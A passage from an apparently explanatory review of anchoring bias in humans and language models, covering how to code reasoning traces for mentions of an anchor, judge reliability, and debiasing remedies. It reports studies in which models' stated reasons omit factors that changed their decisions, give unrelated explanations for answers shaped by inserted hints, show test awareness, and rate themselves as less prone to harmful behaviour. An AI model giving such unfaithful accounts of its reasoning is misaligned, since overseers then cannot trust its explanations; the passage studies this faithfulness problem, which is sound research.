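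Kapetanovic and colleagues required their graders to return a rationale with each score, and collected 185,271 valid scores. Their main results concern the scores and pass rates, but the same set-up could show whether a grader that marks a text down after seeing a low earlier score cites that score or finds new faults in the text. If it finds new faults, a reader could not tell that the earlier score had mattered.

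When Claude argued for a $160 T-shirt and GPT-4o gave a padded list of six errors, neither mentioned the number that the prompt had supplied. These two examples show that such omissions happen but not how often, and neither number was an irrelevant anchor.

### Five ways a rationale can treat the anchor

"Mention" covers several different things, so researchers need finer codes. The table lists five, each with an invented response to the prompt in which a slot machine stops on 114 and the model estimates a pelican's weight. The last two columns apply the SynAnchors criteria and those from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, in which Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that change a model's decisions but don't appear among its stated reasons.

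| Code | Invented example | SynAnchors label | Cited, by Arcuschin and colleagues' rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | "Pelicans are big birds with light bones. About 12 kg." | Independent | No |
| Restated | "The slot machine stopped on 114. I need a pelican's weight. About 12 kg." | Independent | No |
| Dismissed | "The slot machine has nothing to do with pelicans. About 12 kg." | Independent | Yes |
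| Used as evidence | "The 114 may be a hint that they're heavier than I think. I'll say 20 kg." | Constrained | Yes |
| Admitted as a bias | "I'd have said 9 kg, but I've just read 114, and it has probably pushed me up to 12." | Probably constrained | Yes |

The two schemes classify dismissals differently. If every trace dismissed the slot machine's number, one team would report that the model always cites the number, and the other that the model never relies on it. Both would be correct by their own definitions, so a percentage of "mentions" means little without the criteria used to count them.

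Using the number as evidence and admitting it as a bias are both attributions, because both give the anchor a role in the estimate, but only the first treats that role as justified. Whether using the number is a mistake depends on how the prompt presents it. Staying close to the number would be sensible if the prompt attributed it to a reliable source, as some of Jhang's did, and wrong if it came from a random-number generator. With Bose's invented quantities, a guess based on the anchor would be reasonable, and a trace that acknowledged relying on the anchor would be a fairly good account of that guess.

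An admission of anchoring may just repeat training text about anchoring, especially if the model recognises the experiment. Coders should therefore also record whether the trace suggests that the prompt is a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports this measure for 15 models, using cues that reveal which answer someone would prefer instead of anchors. The share of traces that showed awareness of being tested was below 5% in every condition for 11 of the models, but reached 14.1% in one condition for Kimi K2.6.

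A long trace can also fit several codes. It might include a statement in its second sentence that the slot machine is irrelevant and, ten paragraphs later, a question about whether the answer is supposed to be 114. Coding only the first mention would classify this trace as a dismissal. Coding every passage that refers to the number is safer, as is reporting how often a trace contains a dismissal followed by use of the number.

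Differences in reasoning length make it harder to compare how often models mention the anchor. In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning averaged about 117 tokens per answer for GPT-5.1 and about 1,600 for DeepSeek-R1. A longer trace has more places where the slot machine can come up, so a higher rate of mentions doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 is more transparent about what influenced its answers.

### Why shift and mention must come from the same question

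Suppose researchers give two models the same 100 questions and record, for each question, whether a model's estimates move towards the anchor and whether its traces usually mention the anchor. In this hypothetical example, each model's estimates move towards the anchor on 40 questions, and its traces usually mention the anchor on 40.

| | Model A: mentions anchor | Model A: doesn't mention it | Model B: mentions anchor | Model B: doesn't mention it |
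|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates shift | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Estimates don't shift | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Model A mentions the anchor whenever it has an effect, while Model B mentions it only when it has none. Someone who relied on the traces to spot anchored estimates would catch all of Model A's and none of Model B's. This difference would be hidden if one team published the rates of shifting and another the rates of mentioning, because the two models have the same rates of each.

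Even Model A's traces could mislead readers. If all 40 of its mentions of the number on the shifted questions were dismissals, a reader would believe that the model had considered the number and set it aside. Researchers should therefore cross-tabulate the shift with all five codes, not just with whether the number appears.

The preference-cue study comes close to this design. It calculates an "unverbalized adoption rate":

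unverbalized adoption rate = traces where the answer follows the cue but the text doesn't state a decision to follow it ÷ all eligible traces with a cue

It also distinguishes three things a trace might contain: an acknowledgment of the cue, the cue's source, and a stated intention to follow it.

The formula doesn't apply directly to numerical estimates. When a cue favours option B, a researcher can see whether the model chose B. But an estimate of 12 kg doesn't clearly follow an anchor of 114, so researchers have to measure how much the anchor shifts estimates across many answers.

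Researchers could then check whether the shift remains among the runs whose traces omit the number, but this check has the same selection problem as the human experiments. A model's traces might mention 114 whenever the model is uncertain about pelicans, yet omit an anchor of 15 because it looks like an ordinary weight. The traces that omit 114 would then come mostly from confident runs, while those that omit 15 would come from both confident and uncertain runs. A difference between the two sets of estimates could be due to confidence rather than to an unmentioned effect of the number.

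Searching a trace for the anchor's digits can also produce false matches. If the anchor is 15 and the model estimates 15 kg, the trace will contain "15" even if the anchor had no effect on the estimate. Runs without an anchor show how often the number appears by coincidence.

### How far to trust the judge

Reading thousands of traces by hand takes a long time, so researchers usually have a model judge them, and the result can depend heavily on the labeling method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports two automatic methods for deciding whether reasoning models had acknowledged hints in their prompts. The acknowledgment rate was 69.7% with a judge based on Claude Sonnet and 82.6% with a method that combined text patterns with another model. For hints that appealed to sycophancy, the gap was 43 percentage points. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, so comparisons between models may be more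 dependable than the percentages.

The two judges in the preference-cue study agreed better on whether a trace stated an intention to follow the cue. Their agreement was 0.751 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two judges always agree. These judges saw the trace but not the final answer, which is a good precaution for anchoring studies too. A judge that sees an estimate close to the anchor may conclude that the trace relied on the anchor, even if nothing in the text suggests this.

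Errors by the judge change the count of unreported influences. Suppose an anchor shifts the estimates on 40 questions and the traces mention it on 30, leaving 10 unreported cases. A judge that misses a fifth of the mentions will find only 24, which raises the apparent number of unreported cases to 16. People should therefore check a sample of the traces by hand, especially those the judge labels as having no mention.

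### Uncited factors in loan decisions

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unmentioned influences other than anchors. They had seven models make yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. Another model suggested factors that might affect the decisions and, for each factor, rewrote each application in two versions that differed only in that factor. They called a factor an unverbalized bias if it reliably changed the decisions and the deciding model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

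In one test with 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In a published example, one response cited the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as grounds for rejection, while the other found that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. An anchor could work similarly if a model described the same facts about pelicans as signs of a heavy bird after seeing one number and a light bird after seeing another.

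The 12.4% overstates how much the model left out, however, because many of the flips probably had nothing to do with religion. Arcuschin and colleagues collected one response to each version, and a model's borderline decisions can vary from run to run or with small changes in wording. Their p-value implies that roughly 350 pairs flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the flips unrelated to religion were equally common in both directions, they would account for about 260 of the 350, and religion would have decided only the other 90 or so (about 26%).

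A fully candid model that cited religion in exactly those 90 cases would do so 26% of the time. That is below the 30% threshold, so the method would still flag it as having an unverbalized bias. The observed rate of 12.4% is lower than 26%, so the model probably does leave out some of religion's influence, but much less than the 12.4% alone might suggest. This estimate is rough because religion could also have counted against some applicants.

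There are other reasons the result may not carry over to numbers. Religion is sensitive, so a model may have learned not to cite it when granting or refusing a loan, but nothing comparable discourages it from mentioning a slot machine. A sentence about a slot machine is also out of place in a question about pelicans, so a model may be more likely to remark on it, if only to dismiss it. The method also discards factors that models cite often, so it can find uncited influences but can't show what share of all influences they make up.

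### Asking a model what influenced it

All of this concerns what models write unprompted. In two experiments, most of the Virginia students denied being influenced when asked directly, but no one seems to have published a study asking a language model whether a number affected its estimate.

In the nearest experiment, reported in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted short passages containing hints into the traces of three reasoning models. The hints reliably changed the models' answers. The researchers then asked the models to explain the changed answers, using 30,000 follow-up questions in all. For the most extreme hints, the models failed to disclose the inserted text more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated explanations instead.

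Hao and colleagues also found strong activity along directions in the models' activations that the researchers associate with sycophancy and deception. They take this as a sign of a systematic pattern rather than occasional mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the models identified what had changed their answers and hid it, because a model could give a false explanation without identifying the true one.

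An anchor normally sits in the prompt, where a model can recognise it as someone else's text. Text inserted into a trace looks like the model's own reasoning, so the model may have no cue that it came from outside. The model also can't quote the inserted text if the trace is no longer in its input when it gets the follow-up question. Unlike a number from a slot machine, a hint supports a particular answer, which the model can follow.

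Researchers could easily adapt the method by putting "114" in the prompt in some runs and inserting "my first thought is 114" near the start of the trace in others. They could then ask the model to explain its estimate. If the model acknowledged the number in the prompt but not the one in the trace, the 90% figure would be a poor guide to ordinary anchoring.

When models answer questions about themselves, their answers may reflect general knowledge about AI systems. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions about their own behaviour with their predictions about a generic AI agent. The predictions about the generic agent were at least as accurate. On six evaluations where a high rate of some behaviour would be harmful, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for the generic agent. On a capability test, where a high score is desirable, they predicted higher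 scores for themselves.

This resembles the students' tendency to rate other people as more influenced by the number than themselves. But the comparison was not part of the original plan, and it concerns behaviour across a whole set of questions. A model could predict its general tendencies poorly and still be able to report what it had used for an answer it had just given, particularly with the trace in its context.

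A direct test of a model could be stricter than the tests of people, because repeated sampling measures the size of the effect for a given prompt. Suppose a model's median estimate for the pelican is 9 kg without the slot machine and 12 kg with it. After each answer, researchers could ask the model whether the number had changed its estimate and by how much, then compare its replies with the measured difference of 3 kg. They could also ask the same question of a different model that had seen only the prompt and the answer, as the outside observer that Nisbett and Wilson's test requires.

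The wording of the question could also determine the answer, because a model that tends to agree with its user may admit or deny an influence depending on which the question suggests. Researchers could test this by wording the question both ways and including runs in which the slot machine stops on a picture of a cherry instead of a number. If the model reported that the cherry had raised its estimate, its admissions about numbers would be hard to trust.

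## What warnings, incentives and debiasing instructions achieve

Warnings and prizes have done little to reduce anchoring in people, and general instructions to be careful have done little to reduce it in language models. Some narrower measures, such as having people list arguments against the anchor, have worked better. Leaving the number out is the most dependable remedy.

### A prize and seven warnings

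In Wilson and colleagues' fourth study, which offered a dinner prize, students who had seen the anchor gave much higher estimates of the number of physicians in the phone book than students who had not (d of about 1.0). The effect was not reliably smaller when the prize depended on that question. But with only 58 students in four groups, the study could easily have missed an effect that was half as large.

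Students competing for a prize on the physicians question gave higher estimates even if they had seen no number. Wilson and colleagues suggest that extra thought had persuaded these students that their first estimates were too low. If so, the prize made students try harder, but the effort did not close the gap between those who had seen the anchor and those who hadn't.

The fifth study tested warnings on 408 students. One group saw no number. Everyone else compared an ID number with the number of physicians, and most of them also read a warning not to let such numbers influence their answers. The table shows the average estimates for six of the nine groups.

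| Content of the warning | When students read it | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No warning and no anchor | – | 219 |
| Large numbers lower people's estimates (false) | Before the anchor | 641 |
| Large numbers raise people's estimates | Before the anchor | 487 |
| The ID number may raise your estimates | Before the anchor | 539 |
| The ID number may raise your estimates | After copying the number | 501 |
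| The ID number may raise your estimates | After a first estimate | 745 before the warning, lower after it |

All eight groups that saw the number, with or without a warning, gave significantly higher estimates than the group that didn't. The eight groups did not differ significantly from one another, but each had only about 45 students, so a modest benefit from the warnings could have gone undetected.

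The students did react to the warnings. Those who changed their answers after a late warning lowered them significantly on average, though not to the level of the control group. Students who read the false warning averaged 641, compared with about 509 across the three groups that read a correct warning before the comparison. The students who read the false warning may have raised their answers to offset a drop that had not happened. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that students may have been doing what the experimenters seemed to want, but think this unlikely because the answers were anonymous.

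### Why a correction needs the size of the bias

Wilson and colleagues explain the failure with conditions that Wilson and Brekke set out in 1994. To correct a biased judgment, a person must know that it is biased, want to correct it, know the direction and size of the bias, and have enough control over her answer to change it. The correct warnings told students the direction of the bias but not its size.

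If the late-warned students would have averaged 219 without the anchor, as the control group did, they needed to lower their estimates by 526 on average, or about 70%, to remove its effect. Nothing in the warning suggested so large a correction, and the many students who thought the number had barely affected them would have seen no reason to make one.

A person who doesn't know the size of an anchor's effect can also correct too much. Suppose people would answer 300 without an anchor, 200 after a low anchor and 400 after a high one. If everyone moves their answer 50 away from the anchor, the averages become 250 and 350, and some anchoring remains. If everyone moves 150, the averages become 350 and 250, so the low-anchor group gives the higher answers and the anchoring index is negative. In Wilson and colleagues' study, overcorrection would have pushed a warned group's average below 219,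 but none fell that low.

A correction can bring the average estimate back to normal and still leave every individual estimate wrong. Suppose a high anchor adds 200 to half of the estimates and doesn't change the rest, so the average rises by 100. If everyone then subtracts 100, the average returns to normal, but half of the estimates are still 100 too high and the other half are now 100 too low. An anchoring index of 0 after a warning therefore doesn't show that the warning corrected individual estimates.

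### Later trials with people

Warnings might work better when people think of the starting value themselves, since they know what they are adjusting from. In the second experiment of *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (Epley and Gilovich, 2005), 48 people at a Boston-area train station answered six questions with self-generated anchors and six with anchors from the experimenters. A warning increased adjustment from the self-generated anchors but not from the others.

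Smith and Norris, in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the experiment three times with 599 people in total. They warned people using the example of an estate agent who thinks first of the last house she assessed, and asked them to adjust enough to be accurate. When people generated their own anchors, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, had no effect in another and reduced adjustment in the third. When the experimenters provided the anchors, the warning made no detectable difference in any sample.

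FORRT's entry on Epley and Gilovich's 2006 article *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two more replication attempts that included warnings. It records Kroworsch and colleagues' attempt as a failure and Röseler and colleagues' as mixed. Röseler and colleagues conclude that warnings don't change the strength of anchoring.

Paying people for accuracy has also generally failed to reduce anchoring on numbers from an experimenter. In *The effect of accuracy motivation on anchoring and adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson review decades of such experiments and report one marginal exception. They argue that these results don't show a lack of effort, because people often don't know which way to adjust.

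Suppose someone has no idea how many hairs a buffalo has and is asked to guess after considering 500,000. She might say 520,000. If she then learns that she will earn money for accuracy, she may worry that she went too far, or in the wrong direction, and move back towards 500,000. If the anchor were 10, she would know that the answer was far higher, so a reward could only lead her to raise her guess further. Experiments supported this reasoning.

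Being sure of the direction is of limited help, because a person who moves further from an anchor can still stop short or overshoot. Their account is also hard to reconcile with the result of offering a prize in Virginia. Most of those students presumably realised that the phone book listed fewer than 1,930 physicians, so on that account the prize should have lowered their estimates. The study did not show this, but it may have been too small to do so.

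Considering the opposite is a more specific technique, in which people think of reasons why the anchor is inappropriate. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, derived it from selective accessibility, the idea that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Deliberately recalling facts that don't fit should counteract this. When they tested experts in a real-world setting, listing arguments against the anchor reduced its effect.

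In a second study, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the effects of anchoring and of considering the opposite were additive. The technique therefore seems to offset the anchor's influence rather than remove it, so the correction can still be too small or too large.

People may also find the technique hard to use without guidance. The researchers told participants what to consider for each question, and did not test whether people who had learned the general strategy could apply it themselves. The technique's success doesn't depend on the disputed theory behind it. Asking an expert what is wrong with a price also suggests to her that something is wrong with it, which could reduce her reliance on the price regardless of which facts she recalls.

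### Telling a model to ignore a prediction

Lou and Sun tried several remedies on GPT-4 and GPT-4o in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*. They used 12 questions from an online game in which players predict everyday events, such as the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday. Each prompt contained a relevant fact, such as last Sunday's temperature (68°F), and another player's prediction, which was either low (60°F) or high (76°F). The researchers collected 30 answers to each version.

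Lou and Sun then instructed the models to reason step by step, state general principles before reasoning, reflect on their answer and correct it, or ignore the prediction. For each question, they report the difference between the average answers after the two predictions. Dividing this by the difference between the predictions gives a ratio comparable to an anchoring index. The table shows the average ratio over the 12 questions.

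| Added instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the instructions helped noticeably, with one partial exception. When GPT-4o was told to ignore two temperature predictions 16 degrees apart, its average answers still differed by 15.6 degrees. Another player's prediction is informative, especially as the instruction called that player an expert, so following it would normally be reasonable. It is harder to defend after an explicit instruction to ignore the prediction. The exception was a question where the instruction cut the gap between GPT-4o's answers from 575 to 268, though the prediction still affected them.

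Lou and Sun also gave GPT-4 both predictions at once. In eight of the 12 questions, one prediction was above the answer GPT-4 gave without them and the other was below it, and GPT-4 returned almost exactly to that answer. For the temperature question, its average answer was 68.5°F with both predictions and 68°F with neither. In the other four questions, both predictions seem to have shifted the answer in the same direction, and it stayed well away from the one GPT-4 gave without them. In one of these, GPT-4 answered 6 without a prediction and 10 with both.

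Lou and Sun conclude that a model needs information from several angles. But 68°F was also last Sunday's temperature, which was in every version of the prompt. GPT-4 may have used that number when the predictions disagreed, which would replace one anchor with another. The method also requires one number above the unanchored answer and one below it, and someone who could choose them reliably would already have a fair idea of the answer.

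### What helped and hurt on SynAnchors

Huang and colleagues tested seven remedies on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Four of them changed only the conversation:

- A general request for care asked the model to interpret the question carefully and think cautiously.
- Background knowledge gave it a useful fact, such as the number of households in the UK for a question about the country's plastic waste.
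- A second attempt asked it to rethink its answer and give a more accurate one.
- Independent criteria, which the researchers call Anti-DP, asked how it would judge the question without a reference value. The model wrote up to 128 tokens of reasoning before answering again.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on conversations without anchoring and tried two versions of DoLa, a method that chooses each word by contrasting the predictions of an earlier layer with those of the last. The table shows the percentage of questions that counted as anchored.

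| Remedy | Llama: two-step | Llama: unrelated number | Llama: all | Qwen: two-step | Qwen: unrelated number | Qwen: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Request for care | 38.3 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Background knowledge | 43.3 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Second attempt | 36.7 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.3 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 27.5 | 37.0 |
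| DoLa (low layers) | 36.7 | 38.9 | 37.5 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| DoLa (high layers) | 38.3 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Independent criteria | 19.0 | 33.3 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 50.0 | 40.8 |

Asking the models to be careful did not reduce anchoring in either one. Llama was anchored on one more question and Qwen on three more, too few to show clearly that the request did harm. Such a request doesn't identify the number as a problem or specify how much to correct for it.

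Asking for independent criteria helped most, but only on two-step questions, where the anchor is a candidate answer. It halved the number of anchored questions in Llama, but this overstates the improvement because a question stops counting as anchored once its index falls to 0.4 or below. The average index fell by only about a quarter in both models. With unrelated numbers, the same prompt increased the share of anchored questions, from 35% to 50% in Qwen. The prompt may have made the models treat a slot machine's number as a reference value, or the extra text may have made their answers less stable, which this measure can also count as anchoring.

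Adding background knowledge to the prompt more than doubled the share of questions on which unrelated numbers anchored Llama's answers. The added facts can contain numbers, such as 27.8 million households, which may have acted as further anchors. A useful fact should also change an estimate, so if the comparison answers came from prompts without the added facts, the share would also rise when Llama made good use of them.

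Fine-tuning looks weak partly because the researchers combined the original results for questions in the training set with new results for the rest. The improvement on questions outside the training set must therefore be larger than the overall improvement, though the two-step results did not improve at all.

Other warnings and format changes have also had mixed results. Naming the anchoring experiment in the prompt did not lower gpt-oss-120b's index in Bose's tests, and Jhang's five-estimate format helped one model and seemed to hurt another. General debiasing instructions can also make models less accurate on questions about other biases. *CogBias* (2026) reports that such instructions raised three models' average accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on questions about the illusion of control, a tendency to overestimate one's influence over events. Accuracy fell by 21 points on questions about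 hyperbolic discounting, a preference for immediate rewards.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

If anchoring is a hasty judgment that more thought would correct, models should anchor less when they reason for longer. Kraishan, in a study from October 2026, tested this with 30 management decisions from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a version with the biasing feature and a version without it, and models chose from a numbered scale of 7 or 11 options. Kraishan scored the shift as:

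score = direction × (average option with the biasing feature − average option without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

The direction is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model shifted in the same direction as people typically do. An anchoring score of 1 would mean that the anchor moved the model from one end of the scale to the other.

Anchoring appeared in all seven models, with an average score of 0.163 (95% confidence interval 0.111 to 0.215). On an 11-option scale, that is a shift of about 1.6 options. It was the only one of the six biases that reliably went in the same direction as in people.

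Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, then checked how many tokens the models produced. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 to 620 at the three nonzero limits, and GPT-5.1 produced about 117 at each of them. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 often exceeded the 1,024-token limit, and their reasoning could not be switched off. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens a model had produced, and found that bias did not reliably decrease with more tokens in any model.

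Reasoning models were also no less biased than their counterparts without reasoning. Averaged over all six biases, their shifts were 0.031 larger, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.074. This average is weak evidence about anchoring, since it combines anchoring with biases that mostly went the other way. A separate test for anchoring also found no reliable trend with more reasoning, but it used only five decisions. The lowest anchoring score, 0.11, came from Qwen3 with reasoning and the highest, 0.20, from Claude without it, so a modest benefit remains possible.

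Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the anchoring score by 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, or 0.15 of an option on an 11-option scale. The score fell on all five decisions and in five of the seven models, with a p-value of 0.057. Five decisions are very few for such a test. A test that counts only whether each score rose or fell gives a p-value of 0.063 even when all five fall, so it could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold.

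Kraishan contrasts this with the failure of longer reasoning, but the data don't show that restating the numbers works better, because neither effect was significant. Kraishan also didn't compare it with a different extra instruction, such as restating the names in the prompt. Restating the numbers is easy enough to be worth testing on more questions, but a reduction this small would leave most of the anchoring in place.

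These results seem to conflict with studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models. The designs differ in ways that could explain it.

| Study | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Two large reasoning models and nine other models | Facts and everyday judgments | 22% and 25% of questions anchored, against 27% to 61% |
| Kraishan | The same or related models with and without reasoning | Management decisions | No reliable reduction |
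| Lou and Sun | GPT-4 and GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning | Predictions of events | No improvement |
| Takenami and colleagues | Reasoning models and other models as buyers | Price negotiations | QwQ lost less; o1 lost less only with a warning |

Size may matter more than reasoning among the models Huang and colleagues tested. GPT-4o, the strongest model without reasoning, was anchored on 27.3% of questions, barely more than DeepSeek-R1's 25%. Kraishan ran Claude and GPT-5.1 both with and without reasoning, which isolates the effect of reasoning better. In Takenami and colleagues' negotiations, the buyers may also have differed in bargaining skill.

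The tasks may matter as much as the models. A model that reasons about the number of fjords in Norway can recall facts about the coastline or attempt a calculation, so it has more than the anchor to rely on. There is no fact to recall about how much of a budget to spend or what the temperature will be next Sunday. Reasoning might therefore reduce anchoring when it brings in new information and do little otherwise. Running the SynAnchors questions on one model with reasoning on and off would test this while keeping model size the same.

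### Suppressing attention to the opening price

Researchers can also change a model's calculations directly. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減* ("Mechanistic understanding and mitigation of the anchoring effect in LLMs"), with Qwen2.5-32B as the buyer in price negotiations. For each of the model's 2,560 attention heads, they measured how much more attention went to the seller's opening price than to the buyer's own target price. They then looked for the heads in which this difference shrank most when the prompt warned the buyer that the seller was using an anchor.

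They reduced the output of the ten highest-scoring heads to 1% of its normal strength. For comparison, they did the same to ten random heads. They used 128 negotiations to find the heads, 64 to choose the settings and another 130 to test the result. In the table, the buyer scores 1 if it paid its target price and 0 if it paid the highest price it was supposed to accept.

| Buyer | No instruction to anchor | Seller told to anchor | Buyer also warned |
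|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.09 | −0.55 | −0.34 |
| Ten random heads suppressed | −0.10 | −0.56 | −0.35 |
| Ten selected heads suppressed | −0.03 | −0.42 | −0.26 |

Suppressing the selected heads improved the buyer's result from −0.55 to −0.42 when the seller anchored, while suppressing random heads did not help. A warning alone did better, at −0.34, and combining the two did best. Scores on two general ability tests hardly changed.

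Part of the improvement was unrelated to the seller's anchoring tactic, because the altered buyer also did slightly better when nobody had told the seller to anchor. The tactic worsened the unchanged buyer's result by 0.46 and the altered buyer's by 0.39. Results varied so much between negotiations that this 0.07 difference could easily be chance. The experiment is decent evidence that these heads affect how well the model bargains, but weaker evidence that they cause anchoring.

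*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* suggests one reason for the modest effect. In the smaller models it tested, particular connections accounted for the anchor's influence better than whole components did. Suppressing an entire head may therefore remove useful information and leave other routes for the anchor's influence open. General ability tests would not reveal that a buyer had become too quick to disregard a price that was good evidence of an item's worth.

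### Withholding the number

A model can't be anchored by a number it never receives. Withholding the number removes the need to estimate the size of the bias, and if the number is irrelevant, the model loses no useful information. The best evidence that withholding information differs from asking a model to ignore it comes from a study of race and gender, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026). In the study, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision was compared with the same model's decision on the same case without the person's race or gender.

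They measured the distance between the two decisions on a log-odds scale, where 1 means the odds of a "yes" changed by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to decide as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A version without them, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

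All three remedies moved individual decisions further from the blind ones, even though they partly reduced the average differences between groups. Much of this came from a general change in how readily the models said yes. The remedies also clearly overcorrected in some cases. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 at first favoured male applicants by 0.67 on the same scale, but disfavoured them by 1.95 when it had to decide as if it didn't know their gender.

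Christian and Mazor then let the models send a question to a copy of themselves that had not seen the original prompt. The copy can't be influenced by details that the model leaves out of the question. However, the models used this option in at most 35% of cases, and Qwen often left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. Models usually followed the answer from a properly blinded copy, but sometimes overrode it. Having a person or program remove the information before the model sees it avoids these problems.

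The same method would work for numbers, although Christian and Mazor didn't test any. If a model estimates a pelican's weight after reading about a slot machine, a fresh copy could answer without the slot machine sentence. Repeating both versions would show the direction and size of the anchor's effect, which the students in Virginia didn't know. The anchored estimate then wouldn't need correcting, because the unanchored one would already be available.

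Someone still has to decide which numbers to remove. *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) describes a way to automate this. A model splits the prompt into sentences, checks them for possible biases, identifies the kind of bias and rewrites the prompt, repeating the process if necessary. The paper reports better average accuracy across several biases than other prompting methods. With anchors, the model might delete a number that the answer depends on.

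Informative anchors need a different approach, because removing a listing price also removes evidence. An estate agent could write down a valuation before looking at the listing price, then revise it if she learns something new from the price. A model could do the same in two stages. Either could still give the price too much weight, and Claude readily abandoned its own T-shirt price when a user challenged it. But there would be a record of how the valuation changed, even if the final explanation didn't mention the listing price.
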